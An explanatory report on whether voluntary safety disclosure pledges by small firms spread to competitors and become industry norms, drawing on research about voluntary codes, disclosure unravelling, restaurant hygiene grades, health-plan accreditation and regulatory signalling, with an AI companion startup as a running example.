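# When Voluntary Transparency Pledges by Small Firms Shift Industry Safety Norms

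## What is a safety transparency pledge, and what counts as a change in industry norms?

A safety transparency pledge is a firm's public promise to publish specific information about the safety of its products or operations when no law requires it. A chemical company might promise to publish its accident record every year, or a toy maker its test results. Firms also make promises that go beyond the law on matters such as pollution and privacy, usually hoping to save money, please customers and investors, or avoid new legislation. Governments have often encouraged such promises as an easier alternative to regulation, and scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether they work.

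Compelled disclosure, the opposite of a pledge, is information that a firm must by law give to a regulator or the public. Since 1987, the United States has made factories above a certain size report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Much of what researchers know about voluntary promises in the chemical industry comes from this database, because firms had to report the same figures whether or not they had made promises.

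A pledge by one small firm changes an industry only if competitors adopt the practice and it becomes a norm. A practice is a norm when most firms follow it and those that don't lose standing with customers, peers or regulators.

### Promising, publishing and behaving

Suppose a startup sells an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. If the startup promises to publish, every three months, how often the chatbot responded badly when a user mentioned suicide, it has made a transparency pledge. When it publishes the first figure, it has made a disclosure. If it also promises to halve the figure within a year, it has promised safer conduct, and if the figure then falls, it has behaved more safely. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the startup could keep its transparency pledge while publishing bad figures every quarter, or it could make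 the chatbot safer without telling anyone.

People conflate the four partly because voluntary codes do. A voluntary code is a written set of rules that several firms agree to follow beyond what the law requires. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash ranked the codes of American trade associations by how reliably signing leads to action. At the lowest level, a firm only declares its commitment. At successive levels above that, it establishes a policy, sets targets, audits its performance, and publishes the results. The textile industry's code ranked near the bottom because members only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. Chemical distributors had to stop dealing with customers whose practices conflicted with their code. In the early 2000s, Nash found no American trade association that made its members publish the results of outside checks.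 A small firm that promises to publish its safety record is therefore aiming for a level that whole industries had avoided.

Even a detailed code can fail to change what firms do. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, write that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, set requirements for firms' inputs but not for their results. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Many voluntary programs also lack monitoring or reporting requirements. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Harrison also separates outputs, such as the number of inspections, from outcomes, such as emissions. For a transparency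 pledge, a published report is an output and fewer injuries would be an outcome, so nobody can tell from the number of reports whether injuries fell.

### One small firm on its own

Unilateral disclosure is safety information that one firm publishes without an agreement with competitors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose classification Harrison uses, uses the word differently and calls any programme unilateral if no government sponsors it. That includes a code with 190 member companies, which are in a very different position from a firm acting alone.

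A code normally has an organisation behind it. This may be a trade association, which competitors join mainly for lobbying and shared services, or a self-regulatory body, which an industry funds to write or apply rules for its firms. Either can set a common format, arrange third-party verification (a check of a firm's claims by someone the firm does not control) and expel a firm that cheats, though many never do. A firm acting alone chooses what to publish and how, and can stop whenever it likes.

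Industry codes can suffer from adverse selection, meaning that they attract the worst performers because membership hides their record. A firm that pledges alone avoids this problem because no other firm can hide behind its pledge. But a lone pledge does not prevent free riding, in which firms benefit from the reputation that others' efforts create without making the effort themselves. If the public judges an industry as a whole, silent competitors gain from the pledging firm's candour.

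Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that outsiders can do little with one company's figures when its competitors publish none, because they cannot tell whether twelve accidents a year is a good record or a bad one. Campaigners may ignore the figures or, at worst, target the firm that published them, since it is the only one they can examine. The argument is theoretical, and it is weaker for figures that mean something without comparison, such as the number of deaths.

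In this report, a small firm is one with little market share and little influence with regulators, so a company of fifty people that supplies most of a niche counts as large. This distinction affects how a practice could spread. If a firm with 40 percent of sales begins to disclose safety information, 40 percent of sales come with that information even if no other firm follows, whereas nearly all the change has to come from other firms' decisions if the first firm has only 1 percent.

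Large firms can also push their suppliers to adopt standards. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which left suppliers little choice if they wanted to keep the business. Nash adds that codes tend to arise in industries with a few dominant firms, which account for much of the industry's collective reputation and can afford the fixed costs of writing rules.

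Small firms appear in this literature mostly as non-participants. Lenox found that the chemical companies that stayed out of Responsible Care and did nothing tended to be small, and guessed that outsiders hardly minded. By the same logic, outsiders might hardly notice a small firm that did something. Lenox does allow for "loners", firms that hold themselves to higher standards outside any code, and suggests that joining Responsible Care might even have damaged the reputation of a small, clean, ambitious company. The research on codes is therefore useful for understanding what firms do with weak promises but is a poor guide to whether a loner's promise spreads, because large firms moved first in most of the cases researchers have studied.

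### Three tests of a norm change

The obvious test of whether a norm has changed is how many competitors adopt the practice. The result depends on whether one counts firms or customers, because ten tiny imitators may double the number of firms that disclose and still have very few customers.

Adoption alone could be a fashion, so another test is whether firms are punished for staying silent. Bendor and Swistak argue in *The Evolution of Norms* (2001) that a rule is wholly discretionary if breaking it never brings any punishment. In a market the punishment may be mild, such as a lost contract or an awkward letter from a regulator, but there must be an identifiable firm that kept quiet and was punished for it.

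The third test is whether the practice continues if the firm that began it stops. This test draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Brushing one's teeth is nearly universal but is not a norm in this sense, since people would do it whatever their neighbours did. A company that publishes test results only to match one rival is not following a norm either, because it loses its reason to publish when the rival stops. It would still have a reason if it were responding to the expectations of the whole industry.

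Nobody can run the survival test on demand, but small firms fairly often go bankrupt, change owners or drop old policies, and each such event shows whether other firms continue the practice. A norm that passes once may still disappear later, sometimes abruptly.

An industry can have high adoption while its conduct barely changes, as nearly happened with American websites in the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was then urging companies to regulate themselves on privacy. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that the share of sampled commercial sites disclosing anything about their handling of personal data rose from 14 percent in 1998 to 66 percent in 1999 and 88 percent in 2000. Part of the first increase may come from the samples, because the two later surveys covered only busier sites, but the share among the very busiest sites also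 rose, from 71 to 93 to 100 percent.

Retail sites also seem to have lost business by staying silent about privacy. In a survey the FTC cited, 57 percent of internet users had at some point decided against using or buying from a retail site because they were unsure what it would do with their information.

FTC staff had at first given credit for any statement, even a line telling customers that an order form was secure. When they then read the disclosures, they found that only 20 percent of the sites that collected identifying information addressed, even in part, all four principles the agency considered basic: telling people what the site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping it secure. Even that figure is generous as a measure of conduct, because staff graded what sites wrote and did not check what they did. Thomas Leary, one of the commissioners,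 worried in a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that merely mentioning privacy could lead consumers to think they were well protected. If so, the spread of disclosure may have left some of them worse informed than no disclosure would have.

### Why members and non-members make a poor comparison

Comparing firms that made a promise with firms that did not can mislead us about whether the promise changed their conduct, because firms choose whether to make it. Suppose some factories in an industry are already clean and emit 40 tonnes of a pollutant a year, while the rest emit 100. Only the clean factories join a new voluntary code, and the code has no effect. Meanwhile, better equipment comes on the market and every factory cuts its emissions by a tenth.

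| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that joined | 40 tonnes | 36 tonnes | −10% |
| Factories that stayed out | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes | −10% |

Afterwards the association can truthfully announce that its members pollute 60 percent less than other factories and have cut emissions by a tenth since joining, but neither fact is evidence that the code works. Researchers call this the selection problem.

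The error can also make a code that does some good look useless or harmful if the most polluting firms join, perhaps because they most need the good reputation. Harrison expects errors that overstate a programme's benefits to be more common in voluntary programmes that pay no subsidy, because firms that have already done the work can join at no cost. In the chemical industry, however, King and Lenox found that firms with high emissions for their type of production were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known firms.

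Raw figures can therefore make the code look like either a success or a failure. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent elsewhere. But members' plants were also dirtier on average. After correcting for who had joined, the two economists found no reduction that they could credit to the code.

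One remedy is difference-in-differences, in which the researcher subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members over the same period. In the table both groups changed by 10 percent, so the difference is zero, which is correct. The method removes any fixed gap between the groups and anything that affects both alike, such as the new equipment. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) uses this method to study a 2005 rule requiring Responsible Care members to undergo outside audits. The paper compares emissions at members' plants and other chemical plants before and after the rule.

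Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the code. If the clean factories joined because they had already ordered better filters, and their emissions fell by 20 percent while the others' fell by 10, the method would attribute to the code a difference of ten percentage points that the filters caused.

Instrumental variables deal with this case. The researcher looks for something that makes firms more likely to join but affects the result only through joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of the chemical company Dow. If local officials in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company because part of the work is done. Dow may then join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researcher uses the pressure in New Jersey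 as the instrument and looks for its effect on pollution in Louisiana.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 60 percent of plants whose sister plants face such pressure join the code, compared with 20 percent of other plants. If average emissions in the two groups are equal, joining had no effect on emissions. If the first group emits 4 tonnes less on average, that difference must come from the extra 40 percent of plants that joined, so joining cut their emissions by an average of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 tonnes each.

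This method assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only by changing whether a firm joins the code. If Dow engineers developed a cheaper process in New Jersey and brought it to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effects of that process to the code. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments, but they cannot prove that an instrument is valid. The assumption is somewhat more plausible for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) uses regulatory pressure over pollution as its instrument, on the grounds that this pressure affects whether a firm joins but not how often its plants have accidents.

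Neither remedy transfers easily to a small firm that pledges alone, because both need many members and many non-members. The sister-plant instrument is also unavailable for companies with a single plant, which made up about a quarter of the sample in the pollution study. The question is different too, since it concerns what competitors do after the pledge, and selection is a problem there in another form. A scandal or a threatened law may prompt a small firm to make a pledge in March and its larger rivals to publish in June, which from outside looks the same as the rivals following the small firm. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the rivals' reasons, or a comparable industry that had the same scandal and no pledge.

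## Will competitors disclose once one firm does?

When a firm starts publishing safety figures, its competitors have to guess how customers will interpret their silence. In standard economic theory, customers assume the worst about silent firms, so every firm except the worst discloses without any law or agreement. Experiments and market studies mostly find that customers judge silence less harshly, and in some markets a firm may earn more by staying silent once a rival has disclosed.

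### Why silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose five firms sell the same kind of product, with safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five scores but not which firm has which. They pay more for a safer product, and they assume any firm that doesn't disclose its score has the average score of all such firms.

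If nobody discloses, buyers assume every firm scores 30. That benefits the firms at 10 and 20, but the firms at 40 and 50 can earn more by proving their scores. Once they do, the average score of the firms still silent falls, and the next-highest firm has a reason to disclose.

| Firms still silent | Credit for silence | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
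| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

Once every other firm has disclosed its score, the last firm gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this successive disclosure unravelling. If it always ran to the end, sellers would tell buyers everything voluntarily, and laws that compel disclosure would be a waste of money, as Dranove and Jin note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review of the field.

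Now suppose that proving a score costs each firm 8, in the same units. The firms at 50 and 40 still disclose, since they keep 42 and 32. The firm at 30 also discloses, because it keeps 22 and would get only 20 by staying silent. The firm at 20 would keep 12 by disclosing but gets 15 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does the firm at 10. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that disclosure costs generally have this effect, so that firms above some quality threshold disclose and the rest do not.

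The example also has a second stable outcome. If buyers had believed from the start that any silent firm was a 10, the firm at 20 would have disclosed, because 12 beats 10, and the buyers' belief would have been correct. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, costs rule out full unravelling only if disclosing would leave some firm worse off than being known as the worst. In the example, the cost would have to be above 10. Below that, the same five firms can settle into more or less disclosure depending on what buyers already expect, much as a norm lasts only while people expect others to follow it.

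Some buyers may not infer anything from a firm's silence. Suppose disclosure still costs 8 and half the buyers credit any silent firm with 30, the industry average. After the firms at 40 and 50 disclose, the other half credit silent firms with 20, so staying silent is worth 25. The firm at 30 would keep only 22 by disclosing, so it stays silent, leaving three of the five firms undisclosed. If disclosure were free, the firm at 30 would disclose, but the firm at 20 would still stay silent because it would earn 22.5 by doing so.

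Buyers may also suspect that a silent firm has no test result to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to Ronald Dye's 1985 work. If there are ten firms, two at each score, and one firm in each pair has never tested its product, the tested firms at 10 and 20 can hide among the five untested ones. The seven silent firms have an average score of almost 26, which is higher than either tested firm's own score. For safety, this may matter more than cost, since a firm can often truthfully say it has not measured what its competitor publishes.

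The same paper applies the theory to the age of information. Sellers with fresh observations pay to have them certified, and sellers with stale ones keep quiet. Old and slightly older information differ so little in value that any certification cost prevents full disclosure.

### How much a small firm's disclosure changes

In this theory, one firm's disclosure matters to another only because buyers then give silent firms less benefit of the doubt, so the size of the first firm makes a large difference.

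Suppose the cost of disclosure rises to 12 for the same five equally large firms. While everyone is silent, the firm at 40 earns 30 and would keep only 28 by disclosing. Once the firm at 50 discloses, a silent firm earns only 25, so the firm at 40 discloses too. The same happens at any cost between 10 and 15, so the first firm's disclosure has a real chance of bringing in the second.

Now suppose the firm at 50 has only 1 percent of sales, the other four split the rest equally, and buyers weight firms by sales, as they would for a product picked at random from a shelf. Silence is worth 25.25 before the small firm discloses and 25 afterwards. The small firm's disclosure therefore leads the firm at 40 to disclose only if the cost of disclosing is between 14.75 and 15. At a lower cost it would have disclosed anyway, and at a higher cost it stays silent either way.

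So in the basic theory, a small firm's disclosure has almost no effect on whether its competitors disclose, however good its score. It could still matter if it changed how buyers think, for example by showing them that such a figure exists and that other firms are not publishing theirs. In the example with inattentive buyers, a small firm that made all of them attentive would lower the value of silence from 25 to 20, and the firm at 30 would disclose. This effect depends on enough buyers hearing about the figure, not on the small firm's sales.

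### What the argument takes for granted

Unravelling requires disclosure to be truthful, cheap and comparable, and it requires buyers to notice when a firm does not disclose. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions, which also include that firms know their own quality, that competitors do not react strategically to one another, and that buyers know how quality varies across the market.

The theory assumes that a firm can stay silent but cannot lie. But when a small firm writes and checks its own safety report, a buyer who doubts the report has no reason to think worse of firms without one. A firm can also publish only the figures that make it look good.

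Comparison is even harder when a firm discloses alone. The five firms in the example share one scale, but the first firm in an industry to publish has no agreed scale to use. Lenox worries that outsiders cannot interpret a lone accident count, and the same problem applies to competitors' silence. If the first firm invents its own measure, its competitors may not have an equivalent number, so buyers have little reason to hold their silence against them.

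Buyers can infer something from a firm's silence only if they know it could have disclosed. Dranove and Jin give the example of American restaurants, which seldom displayed their health inspection reports until regulators required them to.

### Whether people read silence as bad news

The best-known laboratory test of voluntary disclosure is *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). One player has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver, who then has to act. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, expecting receivers to judge silence too generously. On average they were right, and many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

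*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) summarises earlier experiments on products with a single relevant quality, in which sellers often withhold bad news and buyers remain too optimistic about what they have not seen. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) notes in its literature review that this pattern persists when players swap roles, so differences in skill don't seem to fully explain it. In that study's own experiment, sellers and buyers came from the same pool of volunteers, yet some sellers used deceptive framing skilfully while some buyers fell for it.

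Feedback is a particular worry for safety disclosure because accidents are rare. Someone who buys a bad salad finds out the same day, but most customers of a dangerous product never learn that its maker's failure to disclose was a sign of risk.

Newer experiments have looked for conditions that restore unravelling. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) varied whether players decided simultaneously or essentially one after another, and whether disclosure was expensive or cheap. Sequential decisions and cheap disclosure each increased disclosure, and combining the two led to virtually full disclosure. The researchers attribute this to people reasoning only a few steps ahead. When firms decide simultaneously, a middling firm must work out that the best firm will disclose, that the second best will respond, and so on. It needs to do much less of this reasoning when decisions are sequential.

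A firm that discloses first spares its competitors some guesswork, which is encouraging if it hopes they will follow. Experimental results may not carry over to a fifty-person company, though, because players in an experiment know which game they are in and what disclosure is worth, while the company's competitors may not have noticed its disclosure.

*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) describes an experiment in which two sellers competed and, in some versions, could disclose the result of a quality certification. In the markets with lower quality, when certification was available and neither seller disclosed a result, purchases fell sharply, even below their level in a market without certification. Where products were generally good, more than 90 percent of buyers bought whether or not anyone disclosed. If that carries over, a firm that stays silent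 about safety will lose few sales in an industry that the public believes to be safe, even if the public is wrong.

An August 2026 working paper, *When Public Signals Backfire*, gives a related reason why well-regarded firms can stay silent. Receivers saw a public signal correlated with what the sender knew. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers thought better of their silence. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, and the loss was greatest when the signal was only moderately reliable. A household brand name probably works like such a signal, which would mean that customers interpret a large competitor's silence more kindly than a small firm's.

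Experienced buyers may have the same problem. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers sent 12,301 job applications to real employers and varied what each one disclosed about the applicant's class of degree. Employers read applications regularly and know that graduates can state their results, so in theory they should assume the worst when an applicant omits them, but the results did not support this.

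Ordinary customers may never judge a firm for failing to disclose, because few look at what firms publish. *How Do Consumers Use Firm Disclosure*, a study of more than 24,000 American households, found that people rarely consulted companies' environmental and social reports and almost never used financial ones when deciding what to buy. When the researchers showed them favourable information from such reports, people said they were more likely to buy, but the effect on actual purchases was small and short-lived. The finding concerns general corporate responsibility, and customers might care more about a product that could injure them. Still, customers who don't read published reports are unlikely to notice when a firm hasn't published one.

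### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods in the 1990s, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to use them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from unravelling when disclosure has a cost, and Mathios considers unravelling an important market mechanism.

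But the process had stopped early. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from the fattest. When the law made labels mandatory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels would have given them no reason to switch.

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, are a stricter test because disclosure there cost almost nothing. From October 2011, county inspectors arrived unannounced and asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a hygiene grade from A to D. If the manager agreed, the county posted the grade online and supplied a card for display. If not, the website listed the restaurant as "not participating". Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) collected about 65,000 inspections for *Incomplete Disclosure*. They could work out the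 grades that nonparticipating restaurants would have received because the county published the detailed results either way.

Restaurants accepted a grade in only 58 percent of inspections. The share was 66 percent for those that earned an A, 49 percent for a B and 30 percent for a C or D, the order the theory predicts. But 49 percent of the restaurants that declined a grade would have received an A. They got the same label as the dirty restaurants, though they could have avoided it for free.

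The share of restaurants disclosing declined slightly over the first 18 months, so disclosure did not spread with time. Restaurants also formed habits quickly. One that had disclosed at its last inspection disclosed again 81 percent of the time, and one that had declined to disclose declined again 71 percent of the time.

The cleanest restaurants were less likely to disclose than slightly worse ones. Among restaurants that qualified for an A, about 60 percent of those with no violations accepted a grade at their latest inspection, compared with 67 percent of those with a few minor violations. Bederson and colleagues explain this by countersignalling, in which a high-quality firm shows confidence by choosing not to prove its quality. For example, a job candidate who expects a glowing reference can leave good marks off a CV, while a middling candidate cannot risk it. Consistent with this explanation,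 restaurants that qualified for an A and had better Yelp reviews were less likely to disclose their grades.

Some of the nondisclosure has more mundane explanations. Managers had to decide whether to disclose before the inspection, when they could not be certain of the grade, and the owner was sometimes absent. The stakes were also lower because customers could look up the violations with one more click. Bederson and colleagues accept that such factors played a part, but they do not think any of them explains why the very best restaurants did not disclose.

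Restaurants are mostly small businesses making separate decisions, so the Maricopa case is closer to a lone small firm's situation than most of the research is. It suggests that a good firm's disclosure puts little pressure on its neighbours to disclose too, even when they could match it for free. Countersignalling might make things worse for a small pioneer, since established competitors could come to see a published safety record as something only unknown firms need.

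Los Angeles County had more success with voluntary display. The regulator issued a standard grade card to every inspected restaurant, but display was mandatory only in some municipalities. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene improved substantially under both rules, with minimal practical difference between them. A public authority had already set the grading scale and inspected the restaurants, so a restaurant only had to put the card in its window. A firm that creates its own safety report has to develop its own scale and arrange its own checks.

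### When a competitor's best reply is silence

Unravelling theory considers each firm's dealings with its customers but leaves out price competition between firms. If two firms both prove that they are very safe, buyers have little left to compare except price, and both firms lose their margins. If only one discloses, careful buyers will pay extra for its product and bargain hunters will go to the other, which can charge more than it could if both disclosed.

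Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, showed that this kind of pressure can leave only high-quality firms disclosing, even if disclosure is free. In a related model by Hotz and Xiao, customers differ in both their tastes and how much they care about quality, and better information can make them so quick to switch that even the high-quality firm prefers not to disclose. Dranove and Jin cite a model by Guo and Zhao in which a firm that moves first discloses less than it would if both firms decided at the same time, while the second firm may disclose more or less, depending on the cost of disclosure.

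The most detailed evidence on how rivals respond comes from American health maintenance organisations, insurance plans that generally pay only for care from their own network of doctors. In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin followed 901 of these plans from 1991 to 1998, when they could apply for accreditation from an independent body that published its decisions, including refusals. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the review cost a further $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, 36 percent of plans had applied, and they covered 69 percent of patients. Fixed costs like these are a greater burden for small organisations, and the plans that applied tended to be larger and older.

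Jin found that plans with more competitors were less likely to disclose, which suggests that one disclosure does not reliably lead to another. Each additional competitor made a plan about 10 percent less likely to apply for accreditation. Counties with more plans tended to get their first accredited plan earlier, but a smaller share of their plans applied, and it was less likely that all of them did. Plans with only a few rivals had a weak tendency to make the same decision as those rivals, while plans in crowded markets tended to do the opposite. Jin concludes that plans used accreditation to set themselves apart, which works only while some competitors remain unaccredited.

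Local conditions might have caused these patterns, for instance if patients in some counties cared more about quality. Jin therefore repeated the analysis using the decisions of competitors' sister plans in other parts of the country, much as the research on Responsible Care used pressure on a firm's plants elsewhere, and got the same result. Jin warns that the result is still a correlation, because accredited plans may have chosen to expand into areas with little competition. The measure also counts every competitor equally, so it cannot show whether a small plan's accreditation influenced others less than a large plan's.

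In the models of two competing firms, each has a big effect on the other's prices. A company with 1 percent of the market has no such effect, so a large firm has no reason to fear a price war with it. Large firms may still stay silent because they fear a price war among themselves, and the small firm's disclosure does not remove that fear. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that two firms run as a cartel would disclose more than two competing firms, because a cartel keeps the whole gain from disclosure, while a firm that discloses alone keeps only part of it. A voluntary code is not a cartel, but this result gives a reason to expect that firms acting together would make some kinds of disclosure that none would make alone.

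Jin also describes a case that is more favourable to a pioneer. If buyers first have to learn what a safety measure means, the firm that teaches them bears the expense and its competitors can follow cheaply. No firm is eager to go first, but once one has, the others have less reason to hold back. This does not seem to have been the main force in health insurance, since it would have delayed disclosure in crowded markets, and disclosure came earliest there. It may fit better in a new industry whose customers have never seen a safety figure, if the small firm can reach enough of them.

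Customers may also learn from the disclosure that the whole product category is more dangerous than they thought. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used this possibility in 1986 to explain why no cigarette company wanted to publicise the harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. A small firm has less to lose from such news. If its disclosure cut total sales by 5 percent but raised its own share from 1 percent to 2, its sales would nearly double, while its competitors' would fall by about 6 percent. Those competitors would then have good reason not to publish their own figures, because that would confirm the danger. If they stay silent, some customers may think that only the small firm has a problem.

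## How could a small firm influence larger competitors?

A small firm's pledge can influence larger competitors through regulators, retailers, insurers and campaigners, or because large firms watch one another, though it usually needs help from someone more powerful than the small firm. It is less likely to work through customers, who seldom punish a firm for staying silent about safety. Disclosure by a firm with 1 percent of sales also barely changes what customers think of the other firms.

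### Showing regulators that a rule is feasible

Regulators often don't know what a rule would cost. Companies that oppose it have an incentive to exaggerate the cost, and a company that already does what the rule would require is evidence against their claims. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) is a model of when a firm would go beyond the law to give regulators this evidence.

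In the model, two firms sell the same product, and switching to a clean technology would cost one of them less than the other. The government wants to require the technology only if it is cheap, but only the firms know the cost. The firm with the advantage adopts it early. The government infers that the technology is cheap and makes it compulsory, which raises the competitor's costs by more than the first firm's, an effect economists call "raising rivals' costs."

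One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows what the firm stands to gain. I have scaled it so that each firm earns 100 a year while both use the dirty technology.

| | Early adopter, acting alone | Early adopter, under the law | Competitor, under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is cheap | 100 | 156 | 25 |
| Technology is expensive | 56 | 127 | 14 |

If the technology is cheap, adopting it first costs the firm nothing. If it is expensive, the firm loses 44 a year while it acts alone and gains 27 a year under the law, so adopting first pays only if the law lasts at least 1.65 years for each year of acting alone. A firm that expects a long-lasting law may adopt even expensive technology to make its costs look low. The government then cannot be sure that early adoption means the technology is cheap, and it may impose a rule that costs society more than it is worth.

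The signal works only if the firm profits from the rule despite its own higher costs and cares enough about those later profits. It also requires a rule that is worth having only if compliance is cheap, and a government pessimistic enough about costs that it would not regulate without the signal.

A small firm may find it hard to profit from a law requiring safety figures, because the law would burden it more than its larger competitors. Suppose collecting and checking the figures costs $200,000 a year whatever a firm's size. That is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $2 million and 0.1 percent for one with $200 million. The small firm gains only if the law hurts its competitors more in some other way, for example because their figures are bad. But its example is unusually persuasive, because a large company can hardly say it cannot afford what a company of fifty people already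 does. The large company can still argue that a method designed for ten thousand users would not work for a hundred million.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) shows that a firm's motive to invest also depends on whether competitors can copy its inventions. In a simulation with two competing firms, the regulator set a pollution standard after seeing what they had invented. When neither firm could use the other's invention, both invested, and the regulator required a 97 percent cut in pollution per unit. When at least 80 percent of each invention leaked to the competitor, neither invested, and the regulator required a 90 percent cut.

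Competitors can easily copy a format for publishing safety figures. This helps the practice spread but removes much of the commercial reason to start it, so a small firm that pledges probably needs another motive, such as conviction or publicity. The oil company Unocal, by contrast, had a patent to protect its advantage. It gave California's air regulator research on cleaner gasoline without mentioning its pending patents, and the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with them. Courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed.

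Regulators may also hold back from a rule that would drive other firms out of the market. Puller mentions that in 1998 the US Department of Energy worried about how requiring all refrigerator makers to match the most efficient one would affect competition.

The firms in these examples are large. Arco, which backed California's gasoline rules, was the largest firm affected, and DuPont, which lobbied for limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a leading developer of substitutes. A firm's size may matter less when it supplies information to regulators. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, shows that companies can obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. A small firm with the only published figures on a hazard has information a regulator needs, even if it has no lobbyists.

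### Gatekeepers who can ask everyone

Gatekeepers are organisations that firms need in order to reach customers or money, such as retailers, app stores, insurers, rating organisations and investors. They can demand the same information from every firm they deal with. When Ford and General Motors required environmental certification, their suppliers did not have to guess how customers would interpret a missing certificate. If an app store required all developers of AI companions to publish how often their products responded badly to users who mentioned suicide, developers would no longer have to worry about being the first to disclose.

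A small firm can give the gatekeeper a working example. The store's managers could copy the firm's definitions, see roughly what the reporting costs, and point to the example if a large developer claimed that nobody could produce such a figure.

App stores would still need a reason to enforce a transparency rule. A store that takes a share of sales loses little by removing an app with 1 percent of its category and a great deal by removing the leader, so it may be tempted to enforce the rule only against small developers. It has more reason to be strict with everyone if an accident would also hurt the store, through lawsuits or bad press.

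Insurers do bear part of the cost of the damage, because they pay the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether they could set safety terms for developers of the most advanced AI. The paper predicts that these developers will take too few precautions, because each pays for its own but one careless developer could destroy public trust in the whole industry. An insurer that covered all of them could act as the industry's self-regulatory body.

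According to the paper, developers would face serious obstacles to arranging this themselves because they compete, have to respect antitrust law and disagree about the risks. The paper argues that a legal requirement to buy insurance could increase both their profits and public welfare by preventing an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A startup cannot create such a requirement, and without one a careless competitor can go uninsured.

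An insurer also learns little about rare accidents from one small firm's record. A company with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year has a 94 percent chance of going three years without one, and a company with twice that annual risk still has an 88 percent chance. The small firm's reporting method may therefore be more useful to the insurer than its results.

Rating organisations can treat a firm's silence as a sign of poor results, which customers usually don't do, by giving silent firms the lowest mark. They need a scale, which the small firm's measure might provide, and an audience that uses the ratings. Investors can ask for the same figures before they invest, although existing shareholders in a large company may prefer to keep bad figures private.

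### Campaigners and norm entrepreneurs

Campaigners cannot exclude a firm from the market, so they have to persuade or embarrass it. A small firm's disclosure lets them ask its larger competitors why they don't publish figures that a company of fifty people can. The question is most awkward for a company with a well-known brand that has already said safety comes first. Campaigners must also trust the small firm's figures, since they would look foolish if the figures turned out to be false. And they must resist attacking the only firm whose record they can see, a temptation Lenox warned about.

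Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), who study norms among states, use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who try to convince others that a new standard of behaviour is right. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The organisation argued that armies should treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral, and the first Geneva Convention adopted this principle.

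Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a few states to adopt it. Other states then follow in a cascade, partly because they want to belong and be thought well of, and eventually people take the norm for granted. The cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the following twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States, so the pioneers do not have to be powerful.

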